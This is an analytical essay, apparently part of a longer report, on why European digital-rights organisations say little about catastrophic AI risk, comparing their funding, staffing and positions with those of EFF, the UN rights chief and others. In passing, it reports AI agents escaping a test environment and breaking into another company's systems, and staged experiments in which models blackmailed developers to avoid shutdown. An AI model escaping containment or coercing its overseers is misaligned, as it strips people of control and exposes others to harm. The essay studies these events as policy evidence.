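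People on the other side of the dispute also held their convictions before they received large donations, so money explains the size of their movement much better than it explains their original worry. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It was started in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI, but began working on the dangers in 2005, after its staff realized that a superintelligence might cause human extinction. The field had only a small group of private donors at first, and wealthy supporters later helped turn it into a movement with influence over companies and governments.

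Grants do change what an organization can do. The European Disability Forum used to rely on digital-rights groups for guidance about AI. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, it hired a full-time AI policy officer and now contributes its own expertise. This is consistent with the lack-of-money explanation, but the Forum used the money for its existing mission of protecting disabled people. A rights group given a grant for frontier AI might similarly study bias in frontier models rather than their ability to help someone make a weapon.

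Groups with other sources of income make a useful comparison, but Bits of Freedom relies too heavily on foundations to show much about how a group behaves without their money. Thousands of people donate to it, and it refuses money from governments and Big Tech. But in its 2026 budget, according to *Supporters & finances*, it expects 64% of its income from foundations and only 20% from individuals, before counting project grants. The year before, it had expected 57% from foundations. Five of the seven funds it names also support EDRi.

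noyb, an Austrian group that brings complaints under the GDPR, depends more visibly on its supporters. It had 5,250 supporting members and a team of twenty in 2024, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which describes its public role as speaking up for privacy and data protection. epicenter.works' *Transparency Report 2025* lists 2,127 supporting members alongside grants, and that Austrian group spent much of the year fighting spyware and face recognition. Members can hold a group to its subject just as foundations can. Someone who joined noyb to stop companies from tracking her might be annoyed to find it working on pathogens.

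The lack-of-money explanation fits Amnesty International least well. Amnesty is far larger than any of these groups and gets most of its income from individual supporters, so it should have behaved differently if a shortage of foundation grants were the main obstacle. Instead, it signed the same joint statements as EDRi and the same objections to the focus on existential risk.

Groups with the same funder also behaved differently. The Fund renewed its support for EDRi and CDT's European office with €120,000 each. Both work on the AI Act in Brussels. CDT worked closely on the Code of Practice, while EDRi did not sign the joint letter about it. Homo Digitalis, which got €118,500 in the same round, had answered the Code consultation. The Fund's money evidently did not stop groups from working on rules for frontier models, although CDT and Homo Digitalis used that work to ask for stronger protection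 of rights and personal data.

### Seven policy staff and thirteen subjects

The two best-known organizations in the field are small but not tiny. EDRi's accounts for 2025 and AlgorithmWatch's *Financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) put each at €2 million to €2.5 million a year.

| Organization | Income | Main sources | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi, 2025 | €2.47 million | 72% foundations, 17% companies | 19 full-time, 1 part-time |
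| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | €2.01 million | 96% grants | 27 on average |
| Bits of Freedom, 2026 budget | €2.45 million | 64% foundations, 20% individuals | €1.9 million in staff costs |

No single funder dominates EDRi. Its largest donor in 2025, Vodafone Germany, gave €250,000, and none of its 16 foundation donors provided more than a tenth of its income. But foundations work together and often support the same groups, so a subject that does not interest one may not interest the others.

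Seven of EDRi's staff work on policy. The annual report divides their work, and that of EDRi's members, into 13 subjects, including AI, encryption, spyware, age checks and digital identity. The report does not give the hours spent on each, but on average each policy adviser covers almost two subjects, each with its own laws, officials and meetings.

AlgorithmWatch has more employees, but many of them do research or journalism. It reports in its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), that seven people lobbied in 2025, for a combined total of about half of one full-time job. The register covers only lobbying of the federal parliament and government, so this figure excludes work in Brussels. The entry names five legislative goals, including a public register of government AI, better protection against algorithmic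 discrimination and a ban on face recognition in public. AlgorithmWatch received more than €420,000 from a federal ministry in 2025 for a project under a program to support democracy.

How much a lack of money and staff holds a group back depends on what it wants to do about frontier risk. Signing another organization's letter might take a policy officer an afternoon. AlgorithmWatch's average staff cost is about €51,000 a year per employee, so one person working half-time on the Code of Practice during its nine months of drafting would have cost roughly €19,000, which is less than 1% of EDRi's income. Checking whether a company's test for self-copying by AI models is sound would cost far more, because it takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Coefficient Giving now gives its grantees extra money for higher salaries so that they can compete.

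EDRi had a little money to spare in 2025. It spent about €79,000 less than it received, enough for another policy adviser. But it was also, sensibly, trying to build up reserves to cover six months of running costs, and had enough for 4.3 months. ILGA-Europe's *Treasurer’s Report 2025* describes how the LGBTI federation had to restructure and adjust its staffing after the United States ended its foreign aid. EDRi gave six of its own members between €6,000 and €10,000 each, in some cases to help them keep running. A director who saw this happening to her partners would hesitate to hire someone to work on a new subject.

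Even so, EDRi took up a new subject that year by setting up a working group on environmental justice and digital rights, which began with a workshop for ten people. It also imagined several possible futures while writing its strategy for 2025 to 2030, and sent staff to a workshop on foresight in Vienna. A first workshop on frontier risk would have cost about as much as the one on the environment. EDRi had too few staff to do everything its members might want, but it could still choose which new subjects to take up.

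### What the Omnibus campaign took

The Digital Omnibus arrived at a bad time for EDRi. Its executive director left in June 2025 and her successor started in December. In between, three managers ran the organization, one of whom was also the head of policy.

EDRi helped lead a broad coalition against the EU's deregulation plans. In October it hosted a two-day summit for more than 100 delegates. When the Omnibus draft leaked, EDRi organized more than 130 groups to oppose it, then analyzed the proposals with dozens of members and ran a billboard campaign in Brussels the day the Commission published them. In the same months, EDRi and its members were fighting a proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. Governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position late in the year.

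EDRi's staff probably had little time to spare that autumn. If someone had suggested a campaign on loss of control in November 2025, they could reasonably have postponed it. The Omnibus also threatened laws that the network had spent years helping to write, and unlike a frontier-risk campaign, it had a deadline.

The pressure continued into 2026. EDRi published the letter defending the AI Act in April, and governments approved the AI part of the package in June. EDRi has not yet published its accounts for the year, so outsiders don't know how much staff time this took. The AI part was already settled when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, though EDRi may still have been busy with the data protection part.

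But the Omnibus came too late to explain most of the record. The Commission proposed it four years after the 2021 coalition statement, two years after the British summit letter, and four months after the drafting of the Code of Practice ended. The campaign can account for some of the silence in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, when the later joint letters also appeared.

### Refusals take time too

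A lack of staff can explain why a group says nothing about catastrophic risk, but not why it publishes arguments against prioritizing that risk, because writing them takes staff time. AlgorithmWatch's average staff grew from 21.5 to 27 in 2025. Three people, including its managing director, wrote its detailed paper on the subject that year, and staff members wrote two more articles in 2026. AlgorithmWatch therefore had enough time to form the view on frontier AI that it published.

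Signing the Le Monde op-ed took much less effort than running a campaign, but signing a letter in favor of safety tests would have too. A shortage of staff makes either one more attractive than a campaign, but it doesn't favor the op-ed over the letter.

The kind of staff a group has may matter more than the number. Rights organizations employ lawyers, journalists and policy advisers, who are better prepared to criticize longtermism or a company's motives than to judge a safety test. When they have to respond to the news, they will tend to write about what they know, so a short-staffed group could be more likely to publish a political objection than a technical proposal. But staff expertise doesn't fully explain why these groups have said little, because a group does not need an engineer to ask the AI Office what it has done about the Hugging Face breach. Bits of Freedom hired two technical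 researchers in 2025, but a policy adviser still wrote its article on the 2026 warnings.

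## Do rights bodies and campaigners elsewhere show the same pattern?

Rights bodies and campaigners elsewhere are divided on frontier AI, and so are Europeans outside the digital-rights groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a well-known American digital-rights group, treats the danger mainly as a cybersecurity problem and opposes limits on which models companies may release. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. A French union magazine rejects such warnings, while a Portuguese citizens' group has petitioned the European Parliament because of them. Explanations that depend on something unique to Europe therefore look weak.

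### EFF and the freedom to release a model

EFF is a useful comparison because its funding and the law it works with both differ from those of most European groups. More than 30,000 paying members provide most of EFF's income, and companies less than 5% (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). Its lawyers work mainly with the US Constitution, and the United States has no equivalent of the GDPR. However, EFF belongs to EDRi, so it is not a fully independent case.

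Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, testified to a committee of the US Congress in June 2026 about frontier models and critical infrastructure. He began with surveillance, saying that tracking people used to take so much work that most were protected from it, but a language model could now infer which mosque someone attends from websites, social media and phone location.

He then turned to hacking. AI has greatly reduced the skill needed to find vulnerabilities, the bugs that let an attacker break into a computer. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep such bugs secret so they can use them. As searching gets easier, someone else is more likely to find the same bug, which strengthens the case for fixing it instead of keeping it secret. Guariglia wanted the government to disclose the bugs it finds, install updates faster and pay for software written in safer programming languages. None of the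 joint European letters contains anything like this specific advice about a danger that frontier models make worse.

But he also told the committee that limits on the models companies may release were "neither appropriate nor necessary", because the government could deal with the new security risks by protecting its own systems better. The next month, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a private company. Better protection for government systems would not have prevented that, nor would it stop someone from using a model to help design a pathogen.

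EFF did respond to the breach. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that lawmakers were "rightly concerned" about security at the AI laboratories, and advised them to base any rules on established best practices. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) argued in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the problem may feel new because AI is involved, but that the companies already have long-standing practices to follow. EFF had shifted its attention from the government's security to the companies' own, which is a reasonable reaction to new evidence.

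The advice is sound but incomplete. Stricter isolation of the test systems might have stopped the agents. But a laboratory testing a frontier model now has to assume that the model is trying to escape, which a bank's security team does not usually have to assume about the bank's own software.

EFF generally argues that AI regulation should focus on who uses AI, which products they use and how. Google and Mistral asked for much the same when they lobbied over the AI Act, but EFF has different reasons. It fears that today's dominant companies will use regulation to block competitors. It also opposed government controls on software in the 1990s, when it backed Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who sued over American restrictions on publishing encryption code. A federal judge agreed that code is a form of speech. EFF probably sees a permit for releasing an AI model as a return to those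 restrictions.

European groups and EFF have therefore avoided the topic of catastrophic risk for partly opposite reasons. AlgorithmWatch wants regulators to be stricter with AI companies, while EFF worries about what the government would do with the power to approve models. Both put present harms first. In *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026), EFF argues that AI should never help to decide whether someone is arrested, deported or denied disability payments, and most members of the European coalition would probably agree.

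### Other American groups and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are harder to classify. In 2025, both opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The ban would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk as well as on discrimination, so their opposition helped people worried about either. But it is not evidence that the ACLU or EPIC shares the fear of losing control of AI.

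Two other American groups have gone further. In September 2026, Fight for the Future accepted that the technology is dangerous, though it did not trust the companies that make it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which Marc Rotenberg founded after running EPIC for decades, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a March 2026 text on keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, Pause AI and ControlAI, which all campaign on existential risk, endorsed it too. CAIDP had also signed the European coalition's statement in 2021. So a group can come out of the privacy movement, work on the AI Act and still sign declarations with people who fear extinction.

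American rights groups disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with European ones. If European groups avoided the topic of catastrophic risk mainly because Americans were promoting it, American groups should have been much more receptive, but EFF was not.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute has taken almost the opposite view to EFF's. The institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up to study the effects of data and AI on society, proposed in December 2023 that the most capable models should need regulators' approval before release, much as medicines do. It also signed the March 2025 letter on the Code of Practice. The institute does more research than campaigning, and its staff are used to reading technical evaluations. This supports the earlier idea about staffing, that the expertise of a group's staff affects whether it has anything to propose about frontier models.

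### How Türk joined extinction to corporate power

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer who has led the UN's human rights office since 2022, has described AI's risks in terms that any of the European groups could have used. While attending an AI summit in India in February 2026, he presented inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human-rights risk from the rapid spread of AI, according to *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026).

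In *HRC 63*, his speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's September session, Türk (2026) began the passage on AI by criticizing its owners. He said that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology, and that when they talked about freedom they meant little more than the freedom to exploit people's data. He then sided with the "industry insiders" who see advanced AI as a possible existential risk.

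He gave two reasons, saying that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. The escape is stronger evidence than the blackmail, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests reached another company's real systems, while the blackmail took place in experiments that researchers had staged to see how models would behave.

Türk asked the countries that host AI companies or are part of the supply chain to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. In the next few sentences he raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, without suggesting that these competed with extinction for attention.

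A week later, he published an open letter objecting to any company choosing alone "which risks the world must accept", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). On this view, a company that secretly profiles job applicants and one that releases a model it cannot control commit the same kind of wrong, because both expose people to harm without giving them a say. Longtime opponents of Big Tech can accept this argument without trusting Sam Altman or calculating the value of future generations.

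Türk also avoided the choice between believing the companies and dismissing them, which has troubled the European groups. He welcomed Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He said governments should require companies to report serious incidents and check for damage to human rights, and should have the capabilities of the companies' models verified. He said the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security were under threat.

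Others in the human-rights world have also addressed both kinds of danger together. The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, treat mass surveillance and discrimination as urgent in their declaration on AI, and add that "the biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic". A University of Padova Human Rights Centre summary of recommendations to governments from Türk's office includes independent risk assessments, cooperation on cross-border dangers and limits on excessive trade-secrecy claims. Officials could use all three to find out what a company knows about a dangerous model.

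Türk's warning is good evidence that the human-rights tradition can address catastrophic risk, because otherwise the UN's most senior human-rights official would have found it hard to give this speech. It is not much evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, since he offered no probability and relied on what insiders had said.

He also had advantages that a campaign group lacks. He does not need standing to address the Human Rights Council, or a foundation's agreement that the subject fits its program. His job covers everything from the war in Sudan to femicide in Italy, so he could spend a few minutes of a half-hour speech on AI without dropping anything else. He had also just won a new four-year term despite opposition from Moscow and Washington, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. A policy officer at EDRi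 who wanted to spend a year on loss of control over AI would have to give up far more of their other work.

### Whistleblowers and ethics advisers

Blueprint for Free Speech, which supports whistleblowers in Germany and other countries, came to catastrophic AI risk through that work. Its September 2026 article, *Out of control*, starts with the news that another AI researcher had quit and warned of an existential risk. The article is about insiders who want enforceable treaties and a worldwide licensing system for superintelligence.

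Whistleblowing is a promising way for a rights group to approach frontier risk, because a whistleblower's warning is less open to the suspicion that it is marketing. Altman's company may benefit when he warns about AI, but an employee who resigns to give the same warning loses a salary and possibly a career. The employee may still be wrong or share the assumptions of former colleagues.

It also uses law that rights groups already know. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. If an engineer found that a company had hidden its model's failure on a test for self-copying, a group that has spent years protecting people who expose corruption would know how to help. The group would not need to prove that a catastrophe was likely, or understand the test as well as the engineer does.

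The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies came to the subject from inside the EU's institutions, as an adviser to the European Commission. In November 2026, it and the Commission's chief scientific advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI. They would let lower-risk applications develop faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

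Reversibility is a useful test when people cannot agree on probabilities. If an AI agent drafts letters badly, an office can stop using it the same afternoon. But if a country lets agents run its payment system for five years and dismisses the people who used to run it, switching the agents off may be almost as harmful as leaving them on. Even without knowing how likely a disaster is, a government can see that the second decision needs more care.

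The advisers also want companies and regulators to learn from "near misses", as airlines do. Investigators examine near-collisions between planes even when nobody is hurt. The same approach would cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, which a group waiting for identifiable victims could easily overlook.

In the statement's abstract, the advisers call for safety and security without mentioning extinction, and they ask the EU not to compromise its existing laws. The second request is very close to what 133 organizations demanded in their letter on the Digital Omnibus a year earlier. A European body concerned with ethics and fundamental rights could therefore defend the AI Act and take the growing autonomy of AI seriously in the same text. But it wrote the statement with scientists, and advisers to the Commission don't have to raise money or keep members happy.

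### A French union magazine and a Portuguese petition

Clément Pouré's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* ("Why AI won't kill us all within ten years", 2026), published in NVO, the magazine of the French trade-union confederation CGT, argues that research has repeatedly refuted the idea of an AI powerful enough to endanger human existence. It also sets out to explain why technology bosses want to scare us, and argues that belief in such an AI lets the technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation.

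Pouré may be right about the next ten years, but research has not refuted the danger, and experts still disagree about how likely it is. Companies have mostly lobbied against rules for their most capable models, which weakens the claim about regulation, as it does AlgorithmWatch's version.

NVO shares little with the digital-rights groups apart from its distrust of powerful companies. It writes mostly about work, pay and labor law. It does not compete with the Future of Life Institute for seats at meetings in Brussels, and its readers do not spend their time on GDPR complaints. It still arrived at the marketing argument, which suggests that opposition to big business can lead to that argument even when the other causes are absent.

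But opposition to big business does not always have that effect. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. These unions have at least as much reason as the CGT to distrust employers who want to replace people with AI. They may have signed mainly to protect jobs, but they were willing to sign alongside Pause AI.

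The Portuguese group Cidadãos pela Cibersegurança (Citizens for Cybersecurity, or CpC) went furthest. On 11 September 2026, in Iniciativa CpC's *Só a Europa tem escala para travar a corrida descontrolada à superinteligência* (2026), Rui Martins announced a petition to the European Parliament against the uncontrolled race to superintelligence. A public exchange between two researchers prompted the petition. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, saying that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. He later said that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future AI that improves itself.

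Iniciativa CpC handles these statements more carefully than its headline suggests. It treats the estimates as personal opinions rather than scientific truth, but also as an alarm from inside the industry. It notes that some people see the warnings as fear marketing before a possible stock-market listing. It gives more weight to a complaint from open-source developers, who suspect the large laboratories of spreading alarm so that governments will restrict freely available models and leave the laboratories with a monopoly. The petition covers both freely available models and those the laboratories keep closed.

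CpC's main argument is about a network of AI agents with internet access, passwords and a badly defined goal. Each agent makes decisions that look reasonable, but the combined result is dangerous. The argument does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and deciding to destroy humanity. This kind of problem is familiar to a cybersecurity group, and CpC had already written about OpenAI's escaped agents in an alert dated 31 August.

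Its comparison with aviation is less careful. Martins writes that no airline would let a plane take off if an engineer gave it a 10% chance of killing everyone on board. That is true, but an engineer's figure would come from tests and records of earlier failures, while Hubinger's is a personal judgement, as CpC itself had pointed out. Even so, a 1% chance would still be a good reason to check the plane first.

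CpC is also optimistic about the EU. It argues that neither the United States nor China will slow down on its own, and that Europe has the laws, and a market of 450 million people that no global company can ignore. But the AI Act may do little about a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

### What the comparison weakens

The table compares six of these actors, with AlgorithmWatch representing the European rights organizations.

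| Actor | Legal tradition | Main funding | View of Big Tech | Position on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | EU digital and equality law | Grants | Hold it accountable for existing systems | Takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to the attention superintelligence gets |
| EFF | US constitutional rights | Individual members | Stop it from blocking competitors | Improve cybersecurity; no limits on releasing models |
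| Türk | International human rights law | UN member states | Too few people have too much power | Possible existential risk; agree on red lines |
| European Group on Ethics | EU fundamental rights | European Commission | Evaluate AI independently of the companies | Stronger safeguards for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses |
| NVO | French labor law | Union press | Its bosses spread fear to influence regulation | Rejects the extinction warnings |
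| Iniciativa CpC | EU regulation of AI | Unclear | It cannot regulate itself | The EU should stop an uncontrolled race |

GDPR habits don't explain this pattern well. EFF is based in a country without GDPR and doesn't campaign on loss of control, while CpC and the Commission's ethics advisers work with EU law and want action on autonomous AI. Distrust of America doesn't explain the pattern any better. The wider point about legal tools still holds, because none of these actors has shown how to win a court case about a future catastrophe. Türk's speech and CpC's petition didn't require going to court.

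The comparison is also evidence against a lack of foundation money being the main cause. Members fund both EFF and Amnesty International, yet EFF still put surveillance and cybersecurity first. However, a group with members may be reluctant to change its subject for other reasons.

Opposition to Big Tech is still a plausible cause, among several. It appears in some form in every row of the table, alongside very different conclusions about frontier risk. Those conclusions seem to depend on what people infer from their distrust of the companies. Pouré treats the companies' interest in the warnings as a reason to reject them, while Türk treats the companies' power as part of the danger.

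Concern for present victims does not distinguish the actors well either. Türk spent most of his September speech on people who were then being killed, jailed or persecuted. When Bits of Freedom responded to that month's warnings, it pointed to the deaths AI was already causing, and Türk could have done the same.

The actors who addressed frontier risk usually started from a subject they already knew. EFF and CpC concentrated on hacking and escaped agents, Blueprint for Free Speech on a resignation, and Türk on unaccountable power. CDT had done the same in 2025, when it reviewed the Code of Practice with discrimination in mind. This suggests that a group's specialism affects which part of frontier risk it notices, and that a group whose specialism has no obvious link to frontier risk may not address the subject, even if it has no objection to it.

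We can conclude little from a handful of cases. Most of these actors attracted notice because they said something about frontier AI, and a rights group in Canada or Japan that has never mentioned it would have gone unnoticed. The actors also differ in many ways, so if Türk and EFF disagree, the reason could be the law they work under, their funding, their duties or the people who wrote the texts.

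Timing also complicates the comparison, because nearly all the engagement described here dates from after the July breach, while AlgorithmWatch published its most detailed argument in 2025. Some of the apparent difference between European rights organizations and everyone else may therefore come from comparing statements made in 2025 with statements made in late 2026. But AlgorithmWatch's co-founder and NVO both dismissed the warnings even after the breach.

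The change in Türk's position between February and September is probably the most informative comparison, because his office, legal tradition and general view of technology companies stayed the same. In the meantime, AI agents had broken out of a test and insiders had begun to speak more openly about extinction, and he mentioned both when he explained his position. One official's change of emphasis is limited evidence, but it shows that a commitment to human rights can lead someone to take up catastrophic risk when the evidence changes.
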